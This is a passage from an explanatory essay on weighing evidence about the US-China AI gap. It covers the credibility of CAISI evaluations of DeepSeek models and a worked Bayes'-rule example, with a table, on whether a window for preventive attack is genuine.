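Almost everyone who makes such claims has an interest in the answer. AI companies gain if export controls hold back their competitors, and chip companies gain if they can sell more to China. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. But its record is fairly reassuring, because it has published results its own government would rather not hear. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* rated DeepSeek's models worse than American ones on both cost and performance. The following year, however,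 CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

Another check is to compare the rivals' claims, because the two countries can't both be falling behind on the same measure. An American fear of losing the lead is justified only if the gap is narrowing, which would contradict a Chinese fear of being shut out by a widening gap. Both fears could have some basis only if they concern different measures, such as the number of factories using AI and the ability of the best model.

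### How far evidence should move a government

Bayes' rule combines a starting estimate with new evidence. Suppose a government thinks the odds that a window is genuine are 1 to 3, a 25 per cent chance. Independent testers then find that the lag has doubled within a year. The government thinks this would happen 60 per cent of the time if the window were genuine and 20 per cent if it were not. The evidence is three times as likely if the window is genuine, so the government multiplies the odds by three and gets 3 to 3, or even odds.

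The government must count each piece of evidence only once. Days after the Bloomberg analysis, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) also reported a gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, apparently from the same source. An official who treated the two reports as independent would multiply the odds twice. In the example, that mistake would raise the estimate from 50 to 75 per cent without any new information.

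The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate.

| Chance before the evidence | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

History gives only a rough starting estimate of the chance that an AI window is genuine. If a genuine window is one in which the attacker gained by fighting, between one and three of eight past attacks qualify, so an estimate near 25 per cent is reasonable. But eight is a very small sample, and none of the attacks was between two nuclear powers or over a technology that private companies controlled and a rival could copy within months.
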